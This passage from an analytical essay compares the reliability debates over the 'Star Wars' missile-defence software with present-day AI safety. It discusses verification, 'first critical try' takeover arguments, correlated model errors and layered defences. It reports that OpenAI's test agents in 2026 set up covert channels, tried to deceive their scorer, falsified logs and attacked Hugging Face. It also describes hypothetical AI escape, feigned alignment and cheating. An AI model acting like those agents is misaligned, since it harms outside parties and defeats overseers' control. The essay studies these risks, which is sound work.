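Many useful specifications are nevertheless easy to state, such as that one program must never read another's memory, or that a message must always reach its destination if the network is working. SDI's engineers could in principle have proved many such properties, and AI developers could do so for the software that limits what a model can access. McCarthy was right that mathematicians could prove parts of the SDI software correct, but a proof that messages arrive would not show that the software could tell a warhead from a decoy.

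Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to a given photograph will alter a learned classifier's answer. A proof that covers changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value rules out the attack described earlier. It does not cover rotating the photograph or putting a sticker on the object, so an attacker can use those changes instead.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend proofs to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. They proposed that an AI system should come with three things:

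- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the safety specification might require the patient's blood sugar to stay within certain limits. The world model would describe how the patient's body responds to insulin, food and exercise. The verifier would have to show that the system keeps blood sugar within those limits in every situation the model allows. If the model leaves out the effect of alcohol, the patient may come to harm even if the proof is flawless.

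Parnas's objection therefore applies to the world model as well as to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer it by allowing the model to describe a set E of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof can then show that the outcome is acceptable for every member of E. In the missile example, E could include engines that burn for anywhere from 20 seconds to five minutes, so the programmers would not have to guess which kind the enemy would build.

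It is hard to decide how large to make E. If E is too small, the enemy can choose something outside it, but if it includes everything that physics permits, there may be no program that works in every case. For instance, a light balloon follows the same path through space as a heavy warhead, so no program can tell them apart from their paths alone. In that case, engineers who attempted a proof would at least learn before a war that they needed a different sensor.

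In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued more broadly that proofs are about symbols, and that people's models of bodies, societies and other complicated parts of the world are not accurate enough to support strong guarantees about them. Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism concerns the same gap between models and the world. They said the proposal omits hazard analysis and the checking of requirements, which engineers do before they have a specification to use in a proof.

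Later work has concentrated on narrower uses. Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose proposed applications included balancing an electricity grid. This seems a sensible place to start because engineers already have good models of power lines and generators and can state limits on voltage and frequency precisely. It is much less clear how anyone would write a specification for a general-purpose assistant, which might help with both a tax return and a family quarrel. Parnas's second objection still seems right for such systems.

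### Cases nobody specified

Defenders of learned systems can reply that such systems do not always need a specification. Parnas was writing about software whose programmers had to decide in advance how to treat each kind of target. A learned system can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down and apply them to new cases.

Go is good evidence for this. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so KataGo can have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training. Nobody has written a specification that identifies the best move in each, yet in ordinary games KataGo plays unfamiliar positions better than any human. Language models can also recognise some purposes that their instructions leave out. When METR asked o3 whether exploiting the scoring was what its users would want, o3 answered no. It had apparently understood the missing part of the specification, although it did not act on it.

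The cyclic attacks show where this ability can fail. An amateur who learns about one ring can usually deal with the next, but the defended Go programs lost again when an adversary changed the ring slightly. Their skill carried over to new positions in normal play but much less well to positions an opponent had searched for.

A learned missile defence might recognise the engine that burns for 50 seconds, because it could combine brightness, direction and speed instead of relying on a fixed threshold. But it would have to learn from simulated attacks, which would reflect its designers' assumptions about the enemy. To test it beyond those simulations, the engineers could ask a separate team to invent attacks that were not in the training data. If the system stopped 95 out of 100 kinds, that would be some evidence that r, its failure rate on untested kinds, was low for attacks that such a team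 might think of. It would be weaker evidence about a real enemy, who could spend years looking for a kind that the system failed to stop.

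## Systems that must work the first time it matters

Even if the enemy had done exactly what the programmers expected, SDI's software would have had to work in its first and only war, with no time for repairs. In July 1985 Mohr quoted Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that "no program works the first time".

Short programs often work the first time, so the claim that no program does is literally false. But SDI's programmers could not have tried again if their software had failed in a war. People who worry about advanced AI describe the same predicament when they write about the "first critical try", in which a failure could not be undone.

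### Before and After

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He attributed most of the danger to having to get alignment right the first time an AI system runs at a dangerous level of intelligence. One of his examples was a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Researchers survive the failures of weaker systems and so can study them, but if a dangerous system turned against people, there might be nobody left to work out what had gone wrong.

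Training has the same limitation. Developers let a system act, score the results and adjust the system to make bad results rarer. They cannot do this for an action that kills them, so they have to train the system in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky, like Parnas, would have accepted an imperfect system. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, a much looser standard than Parnas's illustrative 1 in 1,000. He also thought the problem was solvable, and expected that with unlimited retries people would find out within a century which ideas worked. But he thought they would have neither, because about two years after one developer could build such a system, several others could too.

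Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between Before, when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it could kill everyone if it tried. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, compares the problem to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Bob's good behaviour in a trial as the mock dictator of a town would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out.

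Testers might try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one people need to worry about, and that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. An AI that can recognize tests is also harder to trick. Researchers could instead study the system's internal workings and predict how it would think if the opportunity were real, but that prediction would depend on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested under those conditions.

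The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At some level of capability, an AI system, or a group of them, could take control from people permanently if it tried.
2. Nobody can reproduce that situation in a safe test.
3. Methods that make weaker systems safe will probably fail on the first system that has a real opportunity to take control.
4. Developers will build such a system before anyone finds better methods.
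5. Therefore the first critical try will probably end in disaster.

If an AI could take control permanently and nobody could rehearse that situation, people would have little basis for confidence beforehand. Parnas argued only that people would lack such confidence in the SDI software. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict failure, so they have the harder task of showing that safety methods probably won't carry over to the situation nobody could rehearse.

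### Whether a critical try has to come

Almost anything can be a critical try, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Someone who sips from a bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Having only one chance is therefore a concern only if failure is reasonably likely.

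Carlsmith ties the critical try in AI to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to disempower or kill all humans. A single system might have this ability, or several working together might. Many systems might also seek power separately until people had lost control. This could take days or years, and a slower process would give people more time to notice and correct each case.

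Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single system gains such an advantage. Cooperation between systems is harder to rule out. If a company needs a superhuman AI to protect its network from another superhuman AI, each limits what the other can do alone, but together they may be more powerful than anyone who could oppose them. Developers could try to stop the systems from communicating, but Carlsmith thinks some group of systems will probably have a decisive advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated.

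In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable gets past suggests a defence, such as tighter security at AI companies and laboratories. Such measures could postpone the point at which an AI could take over, and might prevent a moderately superhuman system from doing so. The defences would have to keep improving if AI systems did.

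With advanced AI, people may not know when the critical try has begun, whereas SDI's operators would have noticed a nuclear war. At the start of its story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, and people are still in charge, so mathematical ability seems to be a poor guide to when an AI could take over.

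The first premise is therefore plausible, but it need not hold. SDI could not do its job without facing its critical try, and the Soviet Union would have chosen the date. AI developers have more choice, since they can decline to build a system that could take over, or decline to give it the access it would need. Whether they decline depends on what their competitors do.

### What weaker systems can teach

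Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

In his list, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. The dispute is about how much of it will still apply After. Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to show how well-tested knowledge can mislead. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The warnings were tiny, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Scientists who had only Newton's theory and had to make a fast interstellar delivery on the first attempt would have failed, despite extensive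 evidence for the theory.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a 2025 online discussion that a method that works in one setting won't necessarily fail in another just because the two differ. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who predicts a failure has to say which difference will cause it.

Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the systems researchers can safely study and the first one that could kill them. Half of the changes appear earlier in a milder form, and researchers notice them all. They also foresee half of the rest, which leaves six changes they have not thought of.

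The danger this adds depends on how likely each unforeseen change is to defeat the safeguards. If each of the six independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance would be only about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the right figure, so the illustration shows why surprises are likely but does not show that a disaster is likely.

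The prediction of failure is much stronger if an AI is already working against its developers. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so gaining that ability would itself cause its behaviour to change. Shlegeris agreed that this is what makes the scenario frightening. Whether the methods will fail therefore depends largely on whether developers can prevent or detect hidden aims in weaker systems, and experiments can provide at least some evidence about that.

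### If progress is gradual

Many of the book's critics replied in 2025 that AI would improve gradually, with plenty of chances to find and fix problems. Clara Collier, reviewing it in Asterisk magazine, argued that slow, continuous progress would allow more than one attempt. Kraus doubted that there would be a sharp division between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could cause irreparable harm.

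*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is another critique listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* They observe that nobody can simply switch Microsoft off, but it cannot take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend time at a similar intermediate level of power, where they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them.

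A participant in another online discussion applied the same reasoning to Bob, arguing that there would be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last. They would start as interns and become managers, then perhaps mayors and provincial governors, long before anyone made one of them a dictator. People would have no warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making ordinary mistakes at work.

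Yudkowsky answers that gradual change does not remove the need to generalise. He imagines a city raising a dragon. The keepers may learn a great deal while the dragon is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city, and what they learned from the small dragon will have to hold for the large one. It makes little difference whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) makes a similar point about an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers would benefit from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it.

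This answer refutes Collier's claim as she worded it, because practice on weaker systems isn't another attempt at the critical task. But practice can make the one attempt more likely to succeed, and gradual progress allows more practice on systems that resemble the critical one. A keeper who has controlled a dragon at 95 per cent of its adult strength knows more than one who has only seen an egg. Gradual progress may also bring warnings that a sudden leap would not. For example, an AI with a one-in-ten chance of seizing power might try anyway if it expected a more capable rival to replace it soon.

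The most detailed of these optimistic replies, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), proposes that developers first build AI agents they can trust with research projects that would take a human expert a year. Those agents would then build successors that people could trust with two-year projects, and so on. No system would have to align one much more capable than itself, and the agents' capacity to check work would grow as the work became harder to check.

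If each of 20 generations had an independent 99 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chain would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per generation, the figure falls to 36 per cent. These estimates are too low if later generations can notice and repair earlier mistakes, but too high if one generation deliberately passes its hidden aims on to the next, because later checks would then be useless. A commenter objected that the chain needs a trustworthy first generation, while the models of the time still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating suggests that this objection was still relevant in late 2026.

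### Whether evidence could refute the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's most serious charge is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that did not appear in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this friendliness as weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. The critics reply that anyone's good behaviour could be explained away like this. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it is unreasonable to suspect so without specific evidence.

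The critics also deny that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite supports the book's argument. The book's supplement lists cases such as models that cheat, flatter their users or resort to blackmail in staged scenarios, and presents them as signs of alien motives. Barnett and his colleagues see them all as recognisably human faults.

Defenders of the book answer that no existing system could take over the world, so none has had a reason to show what it would do if it could. This answer is consistent with the theory, but it confirms part of the complaint, because bad behaviour still counts as evidence while good behaviour is discounted.

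Defenders could do better by saying what would change their minds. In one discussion, someone who shared the book's pessimism named two things. One was current models having almost no failures on safety tests and no longer doing things like deleting users' code. The other was a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Success would substantially change this person's expectations, though probably not the overall conclusion.

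The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when aimed at the confident prediction of disaster, but not at the whole argument. Describing a safe and realistic rehearsal of an AI takeover would refute the claim that no such rehearsal is possible, just as a realistic test of the "Star Wars" software would have refuted Parnas. Even the prediction has consequences that researchers can check today. If safety methods generalise badly, they should often fail when developers apply them to more capable models or give a model new powers. The record so far is mixed. Models follow instructions far better than they did a few years ago, but each generation has also cheated in new ways.

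### The Moon landing and Ariane 5

Engineers sometimes succeed at something nobody has done before. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example, and attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to teach the engineers what they needed to know.

NASA had rehearsed almost every part of the July 1969 Moon landing. Robotic Surveyor craft had landed on the Moon and shown that the ground would bear the weight. Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, and the crew of Apollo 9 tested the landing craft in orbit around the Earth the following March. In May, two of Apollo 10's astronauts flew another landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface before turning back. No crew had yet tried the final descent, the touchdown or the take-off from the surface. Neil Armstrong had practised the last part of the descent on Earth,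 in a jet-supported trainer that imitated the Moon's weaker gravity.

The ground crew also rehearsed. In a simulation shortly before the flight, instructors triggered a computer alarm, and the controllers called off the landing when they should have let it continue. Afterward, they worked out which alarms were safe to ignore. When similar alarms went off during the real descent, they told the astronauts to continue. The landing succeeded on the first try partly because the controllers had been able to make this mistake in a simulation first.

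The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and destroyed itself about 40 seconds later, with four scientific satellites on board. Its guidance units used software from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number grew too large and the guidance units shut down. The main computer processed their error messages as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket veered off course and began to break up.

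Engineers had tested the guidance unit by itself, but not with the flight path of the new rocket. In simulations of the whole rocket, they replaced the unit with a program that imitated its output. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, concluded that the engineers could have found the fault with tests on the ground.

The Moon landing worked, so Lin's rule is too strong. But Ariane 5 supports the narrower rule that a program that works in one setting may fail the first time it is used in another. Years of successful use on Ariane 4 had made the engineers more confident in the software than they should have been. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar to happen with alignment methods.

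Neither case is very close to a critical try with advanced AI. Ariane 5 failed because its engineers left out a feasible test, so it doesn't show what happens when such a test is impossible. The Moon landing depended on well-understood physics, and the Moon could not detect the mission and change its behaviour, as an advanced AI might. Both programmes could also recover from disaster. Engineers corrected Ariane 5, which flew 117 times before it retired in 2023. A fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a practice countdown in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule and went on to land on the Moon.

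### When the test does the damage

That fire broke out during a rehearsal. Rehearsals of AI systems can also do harm, including to uninvolved people. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag.

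From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR's investigation of what followed. Some agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness they had to use did not allow a break-in. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One agent began leaving messages there by creating folders, and others replied.

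By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the records of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. They tried to falsify those records, and on 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. About 700 agents took part in the attack, though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

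Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that one agent found credentials for Hugging Face and designed an upload that made the company's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the same trick. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models.

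OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Forlini reported that on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day and publicly took responsibility on 21 July. It has since isolated models under test more strictly and monitored their reasoning and actions more closely.

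Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

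People who expect gradual progress can point to this attack as the kind of warning they predicted. It was serious and visible but far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own test had caused it. A more capable system could do permanent damage in that time. Carlsmith's suggestion to keep AI systems from communicating also looks harder to carry out, since these agents found a channel that OpenAI had not intended to give them.

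The incident weakens the distinction between testing a system and using it. A simulated battle for SDI could not have hurt anyone, but an AI agent that can break out of its test can do real harm while its developers are still testing whether it is safe. If such an agent were capable enough, the first critical try could happen in a laboratory, before anyone had decided to release the system.

### A ban, staged release or agreed limits

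Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. As Kraus describes, they propose an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the treaty would require international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips sold in 2024, worth over $200,000 in total. People could keep using existing AI tools, and researchers could continue to develop medical AI under adequate oversight.

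One can argue for a ban without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Kraus thinks such certainty is premature but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. If the risk were 5 per cent, many people would want to wait, especially if waiting reduced it. But unless a ban lasted forever, it would only postpone the critical try. To make that try safer, people would have to use the time to understand AI better, with no dangerous system to test their theories on.

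People who expect useful warnings tend to favour releasing AI in stages and correcting problems as they appear. A bank might first let an AI agent draft payments for employees to approve, then let it make payments of up to $100, and raise the limit only after months without a serious error. At each stage the bank could cancel the agent's access and recover from its mistakes. Kraus sees similar promise in using today's systems to make the next generation safer, and repeating the process.

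Staged release follows the process of use and repair that Parnas described, and it works well for failures that people can notice and survive. It gives much less protection against a system that behaves well only as long as it has to. Staged release can avoid a critical try altogether if nobody ever gives AI systems power that people could not take back. But that power might build up gradually as companies and armies come to depend on systems they can no longer easily switch off.

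On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something between the two, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and the limits would change over time. Before going beyond a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

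Agreed limits would ease the competition that makes Yudkowsky expect developers to go ahead before they are ready. They would also give everyone a definite point at which to stop and look at the evidence. But that evidence would come from systems below the limit, and the companies would have to use it to judge whether the safeguards would work on systems above the limit. If they set the limits close together, they would have to extrapolate less each time. If they could never get good enough evidence for the next step, the limit would in effect become a ban.

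The companies would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower one. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI had partly paused this kind of training after the attack on Hugging Face.

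## Layered defences and failures that occur together

Engineers rarely let a system's safety depend on a single part. A nuclear power station has emergency cooling in case the normal cooling stops. If several imperfect safeguards back each other up, an accident happens only when all of them fail at once, so engineers don't have to put much trust in any one of them. Supporters of SDI made this argument in reply to Parnas, and AI developers now rely on it too, usually calling it "defence in depth".

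Layers also greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but only if they fail independently. By the 3/n rule, about 30 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a layer fails at most 10 per cent of the time. Three such independent layers would all fail together at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000. Thirty tests of each layer, 90 in all, would then be enough to meet Parnas's illustrative standard, while testing the whole system directly would take about 3,000.

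### The Eastport panel's design

The Eastport Study Group wanted to divide SDI's layered defence further, into "battle groups" of a few neighbouring satellites that would mostly choose their own targets. The panel thought the contractors' designs it had seen, which relied on much tighter central coordination, would need software too complicated to write or test. Its preliminary simulations suggested that, while the missiles' engines were still burning, satellites choosing their own targets would need only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence. In return, engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform.

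The panel drew an analogy with America's nuclear missiles. Nobody had fired them all at once, but if one type had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel also wanted different companies to build different groups, so that a mistake in one would be unlikely to recur in the others.

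Dividing the defence into separate battle groups answers part of Parnas's argument. A central program that crashes under a heavy load can disable the whole defence, whereas a crash in one battle group leaves the others working. But Parnas had seen such designs succeed only where engineers could predict the component failures, and where those failures were unlikely and independent. An attacking missile usually fails because of a fault of its own, such as a bad gyroscope. The battle groups, however, would all have been observing the same attack. A new decoy that fooled one group would probably have fooled every group with similar sensors, and the companies that built them would all have relied on the same intelligence about Soviet weapons.

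The layers would also have shared equipment. The panel expected that the satellites firing at rising missiles could also fire at coasting warheads, and the same central authority would have had to give every group permission to fire. Some coordination between groups was still useful, for example to stop too many warheads from reaching one area. The panel conceded that this coordination would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulations.

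It recommended several simulators, so that each could reveal errors in the others, but it also recommended that they use the same models, so that their results would be comparable. If those models had left out a certain kind of decoy, every simulator would have made the same error, and comparing their results would not have revealed it.

### The effect of one common cause

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Suppose an enemy launches 10,000 warheads at three layers of defence, each of which misses 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 10 warheads get through.

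Now suppose that some common cause defeats every layer 5 per cent of the time, and that each layer still misses 10 per cent overall. When the common cause is absent, each layer must miss a fraction m, where

0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10,

so m is about 0.053. The chance that a warhead gets past all three layers is

0.05 + 0.95m³ ≈ 0.0501,

and about 501 warheads get through on average.

| Number of layers | Warheads that get through if layers fail independently | Warheads that get through with the common cause |
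|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

With the common cause, the third and fourth layers add almost no protection. Testing any single layer would give a miss rate of 10 per cent in both columns, so testing the layers separately cannot show which column applies.

Different kinds of failure can also produce the same average of 501. If 5 per cent of the warheads travel with a decoy that fools every layer, about 500 get through in every war. If instead a shared communications network has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing, one or two warheads get through in most wars and all 10,000 in the rest. Testing could easily miss the second danger. Even if the United States could have staged 20 full-scale exercises, the network would have had a 36 per cent chance of surviving all of them.

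### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Spare hardware works well partly because physical parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out. Its faults are design mistakes, so a second copy of a program contains the same ones. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the success of spare hardware therefore does not carry over automatically to software.

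One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The Eastport panel listed it as a research topic and asked for studies of whether programmers tend to make the same errors, since shared errors would count against the technique.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs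 on the same million cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in more than 99 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in some cases eight programs failed together. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may explain why they made mistakes in the same places despite working alone.

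Separate versions may still be better than one, since voting corrects any mistake that only a minority make. The experiment shows that engineers cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates. The experiment may also understate the problem for SDI. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected their specification before the students saw it, so the shared errors arose mostly in the programming. A mistake in the specification would have affected all 27 programs, and the specification was the part of SDI that Parnas trusted least.

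### Shared mistakes in AI

In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the number of cases, out of a million, in which at least two programs in the same language failed.

| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
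|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but for two of the languages their shared failures exceeded the prediction by a much larger factor. The observed numbers are almost identical across the languages, so the agents probably had trouble with the same few features of the problem in every language.

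Developers often use one language model to check another, and here too the value of the second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, compared with the 13 and 33 per cent expected if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

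Using models from different companies helped less than one might hope. Two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second, other things being equal. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

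Some of this agreement has ordinary explanations. People who work separately also choose the same tempting wrong answers. The answer key may sometimes be wrong, and the researchers would then count good models' agreement on the right answer as a shared error. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas a developer who wants one model to check another mainly needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is.

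Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. In its simplest form, let c be the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, and let e be the share one would expect if they were independent. Their similarity is then

(c − e)/(1 − e),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time have an e of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If c turns out to be 0.94, their similarity is about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7 per cent of questions, when independence would predict 1 per cent. The researchers' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

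Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

In another experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

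Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and neither tested whether models overlook the same dangerous actions. Goel and colleagues also note that they found correlations but did not establish what caused them. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two models are independent just because they have different names. The coding experiment suggests that newer systems have the same problem.

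### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine different methods of making a single model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a way to prevent misuse. They calculate that ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the methods always failed together, all ten would fail 10 per cent of the time, and a single method that failed 1 per cent of the time would be better than the ten combined.

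Dung and Mai considered seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or on answers supplied by a weaker model. By Dung and Mai's reckoning, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

- AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps;
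- the model learns early in its development to feign good behaviour;
- later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave generally;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

A fourth technique, representation engineering, alters the model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai think only two of the five conditions threaten it, early pretence and poor carry-over to new situations. Adding it to the other three would therefore remove more shared weaknesses than adding another technique based on ratings. Poor carry-over threatens all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals of their own. Such systems would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have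 a strong incentive not to use them.

Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and most are not based on experiments. When two techniques share a weakness, one condition gives each a real chance of failing, though they may not always fail together. But techniques that look different can do much the same thing. Goel and colleagues mention "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

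Dung and Mai's study left out monitoring, safety testing and outside controls on what a model can do. They consider these measures promising additions because of how much the measures differ from the techniques studied.

### Making layers more independent

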